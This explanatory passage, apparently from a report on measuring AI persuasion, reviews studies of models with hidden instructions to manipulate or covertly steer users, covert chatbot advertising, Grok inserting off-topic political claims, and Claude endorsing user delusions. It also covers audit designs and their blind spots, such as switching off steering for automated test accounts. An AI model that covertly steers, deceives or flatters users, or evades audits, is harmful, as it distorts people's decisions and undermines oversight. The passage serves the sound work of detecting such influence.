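The other approach is to examine the conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but with orders not to deceive. In the experiments on public policy, an AI judge, checked against human ratings, searched every reply for eight tactics:

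- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

The model told to use the tactics used at least one in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model. On policy, both models changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two models. The first should have been more effective if the tactics were responsible for the persuasion. Across individual conversations, maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with larger changes in belief, while fear and guilt were associated with smaller ones.

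Tactic counts therefore predicted influence poorly. The links between particular tactics and influence are only suggestive, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons and the model determined when to use each tactic. It may have used guilt and fear when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look counterproductive even if they helped a little.

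A count also misses any tactic that isn't on its list. Among the e-book shoppers, the best predictors of choosing a sponsored title were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Superlatives appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest, but how often a model used them did not predict whether shoppers chose a sponsored book. These too are correlations, but they suggest that an assistant can persuade largely by underselling the alternatives. None of the eight tactics covers that, and the bank's assistant, which plays down the withdrawal penalty, would probably score zero.

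Coding transcripts for a list of tactics can also flag helpful advice. "You could lose months of interest if you need the money early" is an appeal to fear, but it may be the most useful thing anyone tells Ana. The method assumes that the listed tactics are objectionable wherever they occur and that the list omits nothing important.

### Three views of manipulation

Researchers choose different tests because they disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, so they looked for guilt and false urgency. This view accounts well for lies and panic but less well for selective truth, since a saver can reason soundly from a slanted set of facts.

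The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which works because the target doesn't see it. This explains why a secret sponsor seems worse than an open one. But many people would also call a friend manipulative if she openly used guilt to get her way.

Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argues that manipulation is always careless, though only sometimes hidden. The manipulator picks whatever works, without caring whether it gives the other person good reasons. On a broader version of this view, influence is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care about the person's interests at all. This covers both the guilt-tripping friend and the secret sponsor, but it may also cover much everyday advertising. It is also hard to apply to software, which may not care about anything, though one way is to look at what training rewarded.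 *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a model trained to win human approval has an incentive to get it by any available means.

Whether the e-book promotion counts as manipulation depends on the definition. If manipulation means bypassing reason, the answer varies by conversation, because inventing a book's merits would count but accurately describing a book that suits the reader would not. If it means hidden influence, the secret promotion counts but the labelled version mostly doesn't, even though the assistant used much the same tactics and most people still chose a sponsored book when it was labelled. If it means indifference, both versions count, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random and the assistant's job was to sell them whether or not they suited the reader.

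Indifference is the hardest of the three to see in a single chat, because an indifferent assistant will often recommend something that happens to suit the customer. A researcher could look for it by having some savers say they will need their money within six months. If the bank's assistant still recommends locking the money away for two years, its advice doesn't depend on what is good for them.

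## Measuring influence in ordinary use

In nearly every experiment so far, researchers recruited people, gave them a topic and usually paid them to discuss it. Outside a study, an assistant's lean can affect only people who happen to talk about the subject, and those people may be easier or harder to influence than paid participants.

Suppose the bank's lean raises the share choosing the fixed-term account by 20 points among savers who ask the assistant about it. If one customer in twenty asks during the year, the lean raises the share among all customers by one point (0.05 × 20). Another bank's assistant might slip a sentence about the account into chats with half of its customers and move those customers by only two points, which is also one point overall. An experiment that assigned everyone a ten-minute talk about savings would measure a 20-point effect for the first bank, but not how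 often customers have such a talk.

A study of ordinary use has to measure both whether a person received the persuasive content (exposure) and what effect the content had.

### An assistant that argued in passing

Velez and colleagues measured both in their field experiment on universal basic income. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, running on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences so the new one would feel familiar.

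For four weeks, participants used the assistant without any persuasion about basic income, and were paid for small tasks such as planning a trip. Their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of basic income
- 1,106 people, the control arm, had the ordinary assistant
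- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive chat about basic income during the final survey.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue for basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a related topic such as jobs or taxes. A second model checked each mention. If a mention in a reply's last paragraph looked forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

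Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it comes up naturally in talk about money, work and AI. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably increased use of the assistant.

### How often the argument reached people

Even so, the argument seldom came up. The figures below are averages for the people with the covert assistant.

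| Over the eight weeks | Number per person |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the assistant | about 65 |
| Conversations with an opening for basic income | about 18 |
| Conversations in which the assistant mentioned it | about 2 |
| Conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side | 1.2 |

Most of the loss came after users had given the assistant an opening to discuss basic income. They often wrote something that could have led to the subject, but the assistant took up only about one in nine of these openings. It also argued for basic income more readily than against it. Supporting the policy fitted easily into a chat about money, whereas replies opposing it often described its benefits before raising a doubt.

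After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digests and suggested economic topics on their home pages. By the end, exposure had reached 60%. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks.

A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can still come up with many users, so its rate per conversation understates how many people it reaches. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but three in five people in the group had at least one such conversation.

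### From assignment to exposure

The covert assistant's effect of 0.034 SD is the intent-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being assigned to that assistant whether or not it ever raised the subject. A regulator might use this figure to estimate how far a hidden instruction of this kind would move a whole population of users.

How far the argument moved the people who received it is a separate question. Comparing them with people who did not receive it would be misleading, because people who talk to an assistant about wages and benefits may already have held different views on basic income. The random assignment makes it possible to avoid this bias.

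Among people who took the final survey, assignment to the covert assistant raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Suppose it had no effect on the other 49%. The average effect on everyone is then

0.034 = 0.51 × (effect on those who received the argument because of their assignment) + 0.49 × 0,

so the effect on those who received it is 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. Its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.136 SD, because dividing by 0.51 stretches the uncertainty along with the estimate.

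The calculation depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. One, monotonicity, is that nobody would have received the argument from the ordinary assistant but missed it with the covert one. This is easy to accept here because only about 1% of the control arm received the argument.

The other assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment changed people's views only through the conversations counted as exposure. This is less secure, because roughly one person in six in the covert group encountered basic income only in mentions that did not argue the assigned side. The 0.07 SD estimate overstates the arguments' effect if those mentions also moved people towards that side, and understates it if hearing the policy's benefits described first moved people the other way.

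Correcting for exposure doubles the covert effect, but the open chat's effect of 0.36 SD is still five times as large. Rare exposure therefore can't fully explain the difference. The argument must also have had a much smaller effect on the people who received it covertly, at least by the time of the survey.

### How small an effect the trial could find

An effect that reaches only some of the participants is hard to detect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of d standard deviations is

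n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.034, n is about 13,600 per group. If everyone had received the argument and moved by 0.07 SD, about 3,200 per group would have been enough. Because d is squared, halving exposure quadruples the number of people a study needs.

The final survey had 1,154 people from the covert group and 1,412 from the other two. Without adjustment, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(1/1154 + 1/1412), or 0.040 SD, which is larger than the effect. Velez and colleagues reduced it to 0.018 by adjusting for what they already knew about each participant, especially six earlier ratings of basic income. This removed about four-fifths of the unexplained variation, giving the same precision as an unadjusted sample five times as large.

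A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, so this one had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05 SD. If the true effect was 0.034 SD, the study had a 47% chance of detecting it with the ordinary two-sided test. It had about a 60% chance with the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, which looks only for movement towards the assistant's side. Their result passed that test (p = 0.025). They would have needed about 2,800 people per group, even with the same adjustments, for an 80% chance of detecting 0.034 SD with the two-sided test.

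Low power also means that a significant result could overstate the effect. Only estimates of about 0.03 SD or more could pass the one-sided test, so if the true effect were 0.02 SD, any significant result would have overstated it by about half or more. A large effect is still very unlikely, given the confidence interval.

The same problem weakens two of the study's other findings. Seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect or sign of growth, but for most of that time fewer than half of the covert group had been exposed, and the true effect was probably too small to detect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings also shifted no more than the rest, but they averaged 1.1 more persuasive conversations than those with the fewest openings. If each conversation had the same effect, about 0.03 SD (0.034 / 1.2), the two groups should have differed by about 0.03 SD. The standard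 error for that comparison is about 0.044, so the study couldn't tell whether extra conversations added anything.

### Weak persuasion or a small dose

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that AI may be less able to persuade covertly than many people fear. The argument may instead have had little effect because there was so little of it. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words. People who received the argument got it about 2.7 times on average, or roughly 150 words over eight weeks. The open chat, which was only about basic income, had 212 such words in one sitting.

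A pilot that the researchers ran on the same platform supports the second reading. For nine days in July, before the main experiment, they randomly assigned 4,423 people to an assistant with one of two hidden instructions about social media. The assistant was instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health and not volunteer any harms, or to give a balanced account. The researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so that the subject would come up.

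In the pilot, the slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, five times the effect of the basic-income instruction. Both were covert, but people in the pilot had a reason to raise the subject, and the assistant could slant its whole answer instead of adding a remark. The topics also differed, and the researchers did not preregister the pilot, so the fivefold gap is only a rough guide to how much the dose matters.

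The pilot also shows that such an effect can fade within weeks. It was 0.10 SD three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 for the next several weeks. After about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the rest. Eight weeks after the first measurement, people who had used the slanted version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

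This matters for the comparison in the main experiment, because the researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately and the covert effect days or weeks after most of the mentions. If the open chat's effect had faded at the pilot's rate, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 after three weeks and 0.06 after nine. People who had an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey showed a covert effect of 0.099 SD, nearly three times the average. Velez and colleagues looked at this group only after seeing the results and warn against treating the figure as causal, but it fits what we would expect if the remarks had only a brief effect.

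The researchers had registered a second survey, four weeks after the first, that would have shown how well each effect lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the open chat still had a larger effect than the covert assistant a month later.

Other features of the experiment could have made the covert effect larger or smaller than it would be in practice. The easy topic and the payments probably made it larger. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources. It could try to sway users on many issues at once, though that would give outside auditors more replies to compare.

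Together, the results are good evidence that passing remarks about one policy change few minds. They provide much less evidence about an assistant that slants its answer to a question the user has asked. Ana's case is closer to the pilot, because she was certain to be exposed once she asked the bank's assistant where to put her savings, and the whole answer was about the accounts.

### Did the participants notice?

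The final survey asked whether the assistant had felt biased and whether it had seemed to be trying to persuade. The covert group's ratings were 0.12 and 0.13 points higher than the control group's on five-point scales, and the differences were the same size in SD. As in the earlier signal-detection example, this means a randomly chosen person with the covert assistant would find it pushier than a randomly chosen person with the ordinary one about 54% of the time. The open chat raised the two ratings by 1.28 and 1.55 SD compared with a chat about autumn.

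Most people with the covert assistant probably noticed little or nothing, but their opinions didn't shift much either. Measured in standard deviations, perceived persuasion rose almost four times as much as opinions shifted. An average can't show whether the people who grew suspicious were the ones whose views changed, or whether suspicion protected them.

The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that could deter a company from trying covert influence. However, the covert group still sent about as many messages as the control group.

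### How often people talk politics with an assistant

Whether political steering could matter depends heavily on how often politics comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a week in September touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting came up in 0.51%, and users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

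These rates change over the year. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the September share. A study that measured exposure in September would have missed the peak.

Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. In lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also described voters who used AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. These votes may be the most open to influence, because the voter knows little about the choice and has asked for guidance. A request for plain information also leaves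 room for influence, as Ana's did.

Campaigns have a harder task than assistants because they have to find an audience first. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) contrasts the large effects in experiments with what happened in the midterms. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and 1.7% replied. Even if every reply had led to a chat as effective as the open chat about basic income, which moved 21 people in a hundred, the campaign would have changed the minds of fewer than four in every thousand voters it contacted. The real number was probably far lower, since views on candidates are harder to shift.

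Tadepalli also points to the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversations, because advertisements don't respond to the viewer. Many other things also affect an election, and there is no control group to show how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An effect of a few votes per thousand would be too small to detect in such figures.

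His explanation for the gap is more convincing than his evidence from the polls. People in a study have agreed to give a chatbot their attention, as they had in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI beat championship debaters. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The saving is smaller than one might expect from software that can talk to thousands of people at once.

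Because attention is hard to get, people are more protected from strangers' chatbots than from their own assistant. Someone who consults an assistant every day already gives it her attention, so its influence on a subject is limited by whether that subject comes up.

### Consent and what it does to the result

An experiment's setting is most natural when participants don't know they are in an experiment. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) describes how they posted AI-written replies in more than a thousand discussions over four months without disclosing the use of AI. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's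 Reddit history.

The researchers reported that their AI-written replies changed people's views three to six times as often as human replies, and that the personalised ones succeeded 18% of the time. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but nobody had asked the forum's members. When the moderators found out, they called the study "psychological manipulation". Reddit banned the accounts and began legal proceedings. The researchers replied that the risk was low and that the findings could help people prepare for malicious uses of AI. The university said the researchers would not publish the results.

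Even setting aside the ethics, the study was less informative than its setting suggests. The people who wrote the human replies chose which posts to answer, so those replies were not a randomly assigned control group. After the researchers removed deleted discussions, fewer than five hundred remained, and people may be more likely to delete a post if the replies annoyed them. Following the forum's practice, a reply counted as successful only if the poster publicly credited it with changing her view. The study therefore measured influence that people noticed and attributed correctly, although they did not know that some of the replies came from an AI.

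Velez and colleagues asked for consent before the first survey and told people that they might encounter persuasive information. They did not name the topic or say that the information might come from the assistant's ordinary replies. Asking for consent gave people a real chance to refuse, but it somewhat weakened the measurement. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they invited enrolled, and participants were more often Democrats and had voted more regularly than registered voters in general.

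The notice may also have made participants more wary. All three groups saw it, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the result applies to people who have had some warning. In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a short warning just before a chat reduced the chat's effect by 46%. If the consent notice reduced the covert effect by as much, that effect would have been about 0.06 SD without the notice, instead of 0.034. The notice was probably weaker than that warning, because participants had read it at least several weeks earlier and it didn't mention the assistant's motives. It also didn't prevent the open chat from influencing them.

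A researcher could measure the notice's effect by telling only half of the participants that they may see persuasive content. The other half would consent to a study that withholds some of its purpose until the end, when they would get a full explanation and could withdraw their data. Within each half, the researcher would flip a coin to decide who gets the leaning assistant.

Detecting the difference would take a large study even if participants were paid to discuss the topic, as in the social-media pilot. If the notice halves an effect of 0.168 SD, a study would need about 17,800 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, or roughly 3,700 if the researcher has earlier ratings as informative as those in the basic-income experiment. For a covert effect of 0.034 SD, the same test would need more than 80,000 people even with those ratings.

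## Looking for steering in deployed assistants

In the basic-income experiment, the people had agreed to take part and the researchers had written the assistant's instructions. Someone who suspects the assistant at Ana's bank of steering customers has neither advantage. An outsider can only audit the assistant, which means sending it planned questions and comparing its replies. The bank can also search its customers' conversations, and it alone decides which customers get which version of the assistant.

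### A change users saw and one they missed

Some steering is clumsy enough to find without an audit. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball and, as Velez and colleagues recount, sinus treatments. Answers about baseball almost never mention South Africa, so a single reply was enough to raise suspicion.

A brand name in an answer about meal planning is much less conspicuous. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that slipped advertisements into its replies. Their system identified the subject of a conversation, picked one of ten relevant products at random and told the model to work it into the answer. It also guessed the user's age, job, interests and personality from their messages to tailor the advertising.

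The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They did a few writing and planning tasks, such as drafting a cover letter, and then chatted freely. About a third used an ordinary chatbot, a third used one with unlabelled advertisements, and a third used one that put a small "Sponsored" link beside each reply containing an advertisement.

Between 67% and 88% of the participants in each advertising group noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the participants shown a "Sponsored" link missed it, and only four clicked on it. With the stronger of the two models tested, participants rated replies containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. That comparison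 is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people per model.

Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT before, and some spotted the advertising because this chatbot behaved differently from ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues warn that the advertising would be harder to notice if mainstream chatbots began to do it. Asking the chatbot is not a reliable check, since it said no when one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise.

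Ordinary tests of ability would have done little to reveal the steering either. The advertising version did about as well as the original on four of six standard benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two, so an auditor has to test for steering directly.

### Auditing replies from outside

In the simplest audit, the auditor sends the same prompts every week and compares the answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that this could reveal when an assistant's replies become more political. The auditor has to start before the change, because she can't question an old version after the company has withdrawn it. She should also use the public app, which includes the hidden instructions that the company adds for ordinary users. Developers can often reach the same model by another route that leaves those instructions out.

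Replies can change for reasons other than steering. If an update makes answers longer, for example, mentions of every product may rise. The auditor can check this by also counting mentions of rival products.

An auditor can use paired prompts without access to an earlier version of the assistant. She writes two prompts that differ in one detail and sends each many times. To test the bank's assistant, she could describe two accounts with invented terms and swap which one carries the bank's name. Suppose the assistant recommends the fixed-term account 70% of the time when the bank sells it and 45% of the time when a rival does. The bank's name then raises the recommendation rate by 25 percentage points, and the auditor can measure this without deciding which account is better.

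The auditor can also vary the user instead of the product, but the results are harder to interpret because a good adviser might give different advice to savers of 25 and 70. The test works best with details that should make no difference, such as which party a user supports when asking what causes inflation. The test account also has to have a history like a real customer's. Tang and colleagues' system learned about people from their earlier messages, so an auditor with a new account could miss advertisements meant for particular users.

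Some steering appears only after several messages. The assistant that covertly argued about basic income did so only once a related subject came up. To find this kind of steering, an auditor can have a second language model play the customer, with instructions about her savings, her plans and how readily she objects. The auditor can then run thousands of long conversations at low cost. However, real customers may say things that the simulated one doesn't, and a company could switch off the steering for accounts that look automated. A change in the simulated customer's stated views is also not evidence of how the steering affects people.

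### An audit in numbers

Suppose an auditor sends 500 different questions about money before and after an update. A budgeting app appears in 10 replies (2%) before the update and 25 (5%) after it. If the update made no difference, the best estimate of the underlying rate is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%. The standard error of the difference is then

√[0.035 × 0.965 × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 0.0116,

or 1.16 percentage points. The rise of three points is about 2.6 times that (z ≈ 2.6). Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in one direction or the other, about once in a hundred tries.

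That would be fairly strong evidence if the auditor had chosen the app in advance. But suppose she ran the same test on 50 topics and this was the largest change. Even if the update had affected none of them, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one difference this large. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each test is then 0.1%, which requires a z of about 3.3, and the z for the app's rise is lower.

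More prompts would help. If the true rates are 2% and 5%, sending about 1,300 prompts both before and after the update would give an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. The prompts should differ from one another, because sending ten questions 130 times each would mostly provide information about those ten questions.

Because the auditor sent the same prompts both times, she can also compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the 10 prompts that led to a mention before the update did so again afterward, along with 15 others. All 15 changes would then be in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries, so the result would pass. If the mentions after the update came from 25 different prompts instead, with 10 lost and 25 gained, the result would still fail.

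Another option is to treat the first result as a lead and retest that topic with new prompts. The auditor needs the old version's answers to those prompts, so she should save a reserve set of prompts and answers before every update.

Even a result that passes shows only that the replies changed. A sponsorship could explain the rise, but so could new training data or different search results. Many participants in the advertising study couldn't tell a paid mention from an ordinary one, and an auditor who sees only replies may have the same difficulty. She also can't tell from the replies whether anyone downloaded the app.

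### How many conversations to search

Rare steering is easy to miss in a small sample. The covert assistant in the basic-income experiment raised the subject in 3.4% of conversations. The chance that n randomly chosen conversations all miss it is 0.966ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.966) ≈ 87.

An auditor who already suspected the subject could do better by asking about jobs, taxes or automation. The assistant steered about one in nine such conversations, so 26 would be enough. Covering 50 possible subjects this way would take 1,300 conversations. Targeted prompts are therefore efficient for checking a suspicion, but random conversations are better for finding a subject nobody had suspected.

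Outsiders rarely have a random sample of a company's conversations, but they can replay prompts from public collections. Tang and colleagues gave their chatbot 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 433 of its replies mentioned the advertised product.

One suspicious reply is seldom enough to show that an assistant is steering users. An ordinary assistant may also mention basic income when someone asks about automation, so the auditor needs enough conversations to compare rates, as with the budgeting app.

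### What a provider's logs can show

A provider already has its users' real conversations and can use language models to sort them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a chat could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

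A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded chats with little relevance, such as routine coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risk in the remaining 110,233 chats on a scale from none to severe. Confirming a user's delusion, for example, counted as a severe risk to beliefs. The larger model also looked for signs that a risk had become real, such as a user regretting sending a message the assistant had written. The table combines figures from the paper with those in Anthropic's summary of it.

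| What the chat could distort | Mild risk | Moderate risk | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In 100 million assistant conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk to beliefs. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of chats about software.

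The assistant rarely invented falsehoods. Most often it endorsed what the user already believed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for the moral verdicts and ready-made messages that the classifier flagged. The study therefore mostly found the assistant pushing people further in a direction they had chosen, rather than towards a side the company favoured.

The same method could easily miss a lean like the bank's, because the classifier reads one conversation at a time and advice to choose the fixed-term account looks reasonable in most individual chats. The bank can see the lean only by comparing many chats and finding that its assistant gives the same advice to nearly everyone, including people who say they will need their money soon.

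### How accurate the classifier was

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the risks in the table, and four covered circumstances that might make those risks worse, such as emotional attachment to the assistant. Opus matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

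The sample also deliberately included many severe cases, so it can't show how often the classifier raises a false alarm in an ordinary chat. Severe cases are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate could account for much of the reported figure. If Opus wrongly gave a "severe" rating for beliefs to one in 150 of the conversations it read, those errors alone would make up 0.049% of all conversations, nearly two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. A sample of fifty conversations is too small to rule out an error rate of one in 150.

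Other errors would make the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier rated as a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

### Why a transcript shows risk and not effect

Users of Claude.ai can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Chats with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated chat. The share was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Users in the second group may not have known anything had gone wrong. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and there is no way to tell from them how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

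A transcript also has no control group. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" might have believed the same thing a week earlier, and one who says nothing might have changed her mind completely. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user from advice in one chat to its consequences in another.

Expressions of regret are particularly unsuited to measuring undetected influence, since they come only from people who noticed that they were influenced. Even those people may never return to tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the true rates are probably higher than those in the last column of the table.

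Trends over time are hard to interpret too. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models might be responsible, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings. People may also have complained less about simple mistakes as the models improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. A shift towards riskier subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

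### Predicting belief change from the dialogue

If a model could infer from a chat how far the user's opinion had moved, a provider could estimate influence without surveying users. Shen and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on their 1,035 participants' conversations. The participants had rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an assistant. Four language models received the transcript, the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second.

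The predicted and actual changes correlated at .38 to .46. GPT-4o did best, with an average miss of 14 points. Its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 20 points, compared with 22 for the weakest model. The actual changes had an SD of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would also have given an error of about 22. GPT-4o's error in predicting an individual's change was therefore only about a tenth lower than that of a guess that ignored the chat. Newer models may do better, since all four tested models are now well behind the best.

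Some of the models' success may not have come from the dialogue, because they were given each person's first rating and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle. Comparing their predictions with ones based on the first rating alone would show how much the transcript adds.

Tools for detecting manipulation did worse still. Shen and colleagues applied measures from four earlier projects to the same conversations, and most had almost no correlation with how far people's opinions moved. The best measure, a simple score for overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of .14. Similarly, in the experiments that coded tactics, the model that used more of them did not change more minds.

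Averaging predictions over thousands of users would largely cancel out individual errors but leave any consistent bias. Three of the models overestimated or underestimated the average change by one to three points. The covert basic-income assistant's effect would be smaller than that, at less than one point on a 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 25. A provider could compare predictions for two versions of its assistant, which would cancel out the bias if it were the same for both, but the bias may vary with the style of conversation.

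### Withholding a change from a random group

A provider can measure effects on people directly by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version. Suppose 100,000 customers use the bank's assistant in the month after an update, and the bank has kept a random 10% of them on the old version. Of the 90,000 customers with the update, 12% open a fixed-term account, compared with 11% of the 10,000 without it. The update raised the share by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The bank could also send both groups a short survey about savings.

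No AI company appears to have published a holdout experiment that measures its own users' opinions. The basic-income experiment comes close, but academics built its assistant for the study.

Comparing users with a holdout group can still mislead, because an update often changes many things at once. If the new version is also faster and easier to understand, the one-point rise can't be attributed to a lean towards the fixed-term account. To isolate the lean, the bank would have to give both groups the same new model and, for the holdout group, remove only the instruction to favour that account.

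As in any randomised experiment, the bank has to compare everyone it assigned, including people who never mentioned savings, and check who didn't answer the survey. Customers can also pass the new assistant's advice to relatives in the other group, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Slow effects, such as the effect of a year of advice, are hard to measure with a holdout, because a long holdout denies some customers improvements and perhaps security fixes.

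### Surveying users across a staggered release

Companies often release a product in one place before another, which allows a weaker comparison. Suppose the bank launches its new assistant in Scotland in March and in Wales in June, and surveys customers in both places in February and May.

| Average rating of the fixed-term account | February | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland (has the assistant from March) | 50 | 56 | +6 |
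| Wales (still waiting) | 48 | 52 | +4 |

The estimated effect is 6 − 4, or two points. Subtracting the change in Wales removes anything that affected both places equally, such as news of falling interest rates. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that, without the launch, ratings in Scotland would also have risen by four points.

A local advertising campaign could break that assumption, as could the bank's decision to launch first where it expected the most interest. The assistant might also attract new customers in Scotland, so that the people who answer in May differ from those who answered in February. Surveying the same people each time solves this last problem. For the others, the bank can check whether ratings in the two places moved together in the months before the launch. It would be better to divide the country into many areas and randomize the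 order of release, because with only two areas, one local event could explain the whole difference, however many people answered.

The comparison ends in June, when Wales gets the assistant too. After that, nobody is left to show what would have happened without it.

Neither design requires anyone to read conversations, which helps protect privacy. The provider needs only a record of which version each person got and their later answers or choices. To estimate the effect on people who received the persuasive content, it also needs to know who received it. A classifier could record only a yes or no for each user, although even a note that someone discussed abortion or debt can be sensitive.

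Stronger privacy protection makes results harder to check. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that gives researchers summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. They found that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Outsiders can't read the transcripts to check them, and the company decides what to study and publish.

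### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this evidence legally relevant. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI, and the German regulator confirms in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* that the ban has been in place since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a practice has to meet four conditions together:

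- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
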